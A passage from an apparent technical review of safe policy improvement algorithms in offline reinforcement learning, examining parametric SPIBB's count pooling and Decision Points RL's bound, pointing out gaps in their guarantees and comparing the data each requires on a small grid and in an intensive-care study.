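Engelen and colleagues observe that existing methods need so many samples that users set the threshold by hand instead of deriving it. Their algorithm, parametric SPIBB, reaches a high threshold with less data by adding up the counts of all state-action pairs that share the same transition probabilities and comparing the total with N∧. It assumes that the user knows which pairs share probabilities, though not what those probabilities are. In Frozen Lake, for example, one slip probability governs every move.

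On the 2019 grid, nine of the 25 cells do not touch a wall. If the user knows that moves slip in the same way in all of them, their 36 state-action pairs can share one count. The threshold itself does not change. With the two-way bound it is still 17.4 million for ζ = 0.1, but this is now the total for 36 pairs, or about 480,000 each. (The version of the formula that Engelen and colleagues print lacks the square on ζ. At ζ = 0.1 this makes the threshold ten times too low.)

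They also remove actions before looking at any data. Using only the knowledge of which transitions are possible, they compute the return that would follow each action if every random outcome were the best possible for the agent, and the return if every outcome were the worst. They remove an action when these bounds show that an optimal policy would never take it, whatever the transition probabilities are. This leaves fewer state-action pairs that need observations. They report that their techniques together improve data efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

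Engelen and colleagues state that pooling does not affect the correctness proof of SPIBB, because it only merges identical experiments. This is right for a single transition, but the proof of Theorem 2 relies on N∧ recorded runs of a whole option, and two actions with the same immediate transition probabilities can have very different consequences later.

The problem appears in a variation on the clinic example, where the doctors refer each patient to one of two specialists who each offer a single treatment. They sent 98 patients to specialist B, who cures 70%, and two to specialist A, who cures 40%. Both referrals have the same transition probabilities because the patient always arrives, so their counts pool to 100 and both pass a threshold of 10. With only two observations, specialist A's treatment is in the bootstrapped set, but copying the baseline has no effect there because no other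 action is available.

There is a 16% chance that both of A's patients recovered, in which case the referral to A has the highest estimated value and parametric SPIBB sends everyone to A. Basic RL makes the same mistake. Ordinary Π_b-SPIBB would keep the referral to A at 2%, because that referral has only two observations of its own. A higher threshold does not prevent the error if specialist B has seen enough patients to lift the pooled count above it. Pooling is harmless when the later consequences are also well observed, but the guarantee needs to include that condition.

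### A smaller bound for a different algorithm

Sharma and colleagues criticise SPIBB's guarantee as loose in practice, as well as its need for a known baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem for Decision Points RL limits the loss to

(V_max / (1−γ)) · √( (1/N∧) · log(C/δ) ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. (The last line of their proof has 2N∧ in place of N∧, which would halve the required threshold.)

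C cannot exceed the number of state-action pairs in the model, and it is much smaller when the baseline visits only a few states. The data determine which pairs count towards C, so a cautious user would replace it with |𝒳||𝒜|. This raises the required number of observations only slightly, because C is inside the logarithm. On the 2019 grid, with all 100 pairs counted, ζ = 0.1 requires about 276,000 observations per pair.

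The table lists the requirements for that grid with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and ζ = δ = 0.1, not counting any improvement in M̂.

| Guarantee | Observations per pair | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | 31.9 million | Π_b-SPIBB |
| Two-way steps (Wienhöft and colleagues) | 17.4 million | Π_b-SPIBB |
| Theorem 2 with the conjectured tighter lemma | 8.0 million | Π_b-SPIBB, if the lemma holds |
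| Theorem of Scholl and colleagues | 2.4 million | Policies in Π_b that are advantageous |
| Theorem of Sharma and colleagues | 276,000 | Decision Points RL |

The two lowest requirements apply only to policies whose choices look good when the baseline makes the later decisions. They also count trajectories instead of visits, so the amount of data needed can be higher than the stated number.

Sharma and colleagues compared the bounds on an environment with a growing number of rarely visited states, and theirs was the tightest. But in their performance tests, they chose thresholds the same way earlier researchers had. On a 10-by-10 grid, they simulated an expert that acts optimally except in a few states, where it picks the worst action 90% of the time. They tried thresholds from 1 to 30 and found that 20 worked well for both their method and SPIBB. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, their bound at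 N∧ = 20 is at least 6.8V_max even if only one state-action pair passes the threshold, whereas no policy can lose more than V_max.

On the same grid, SPIBB's results in the worst runs became clearly poorer when it had to estimate the baseline from the data. Decision Points RL, which never uses the baseline's probabilities, did better.

They also applied a version for continuous states to the records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The training data covered 500 patient trajectories with 28,944 transitions and 16 possible treatments. With a threshold of 50 similar cases, the algorithm left more than 95% of decisions to the doctors. It was the only method compared whose estimated performance exceeded current practice, but this estimate came from historical records, not a trial on patients. The whole training set has about a tenth of the observations that their theorem for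 finite environments would require for one state-action pair on the 25-cell grid.
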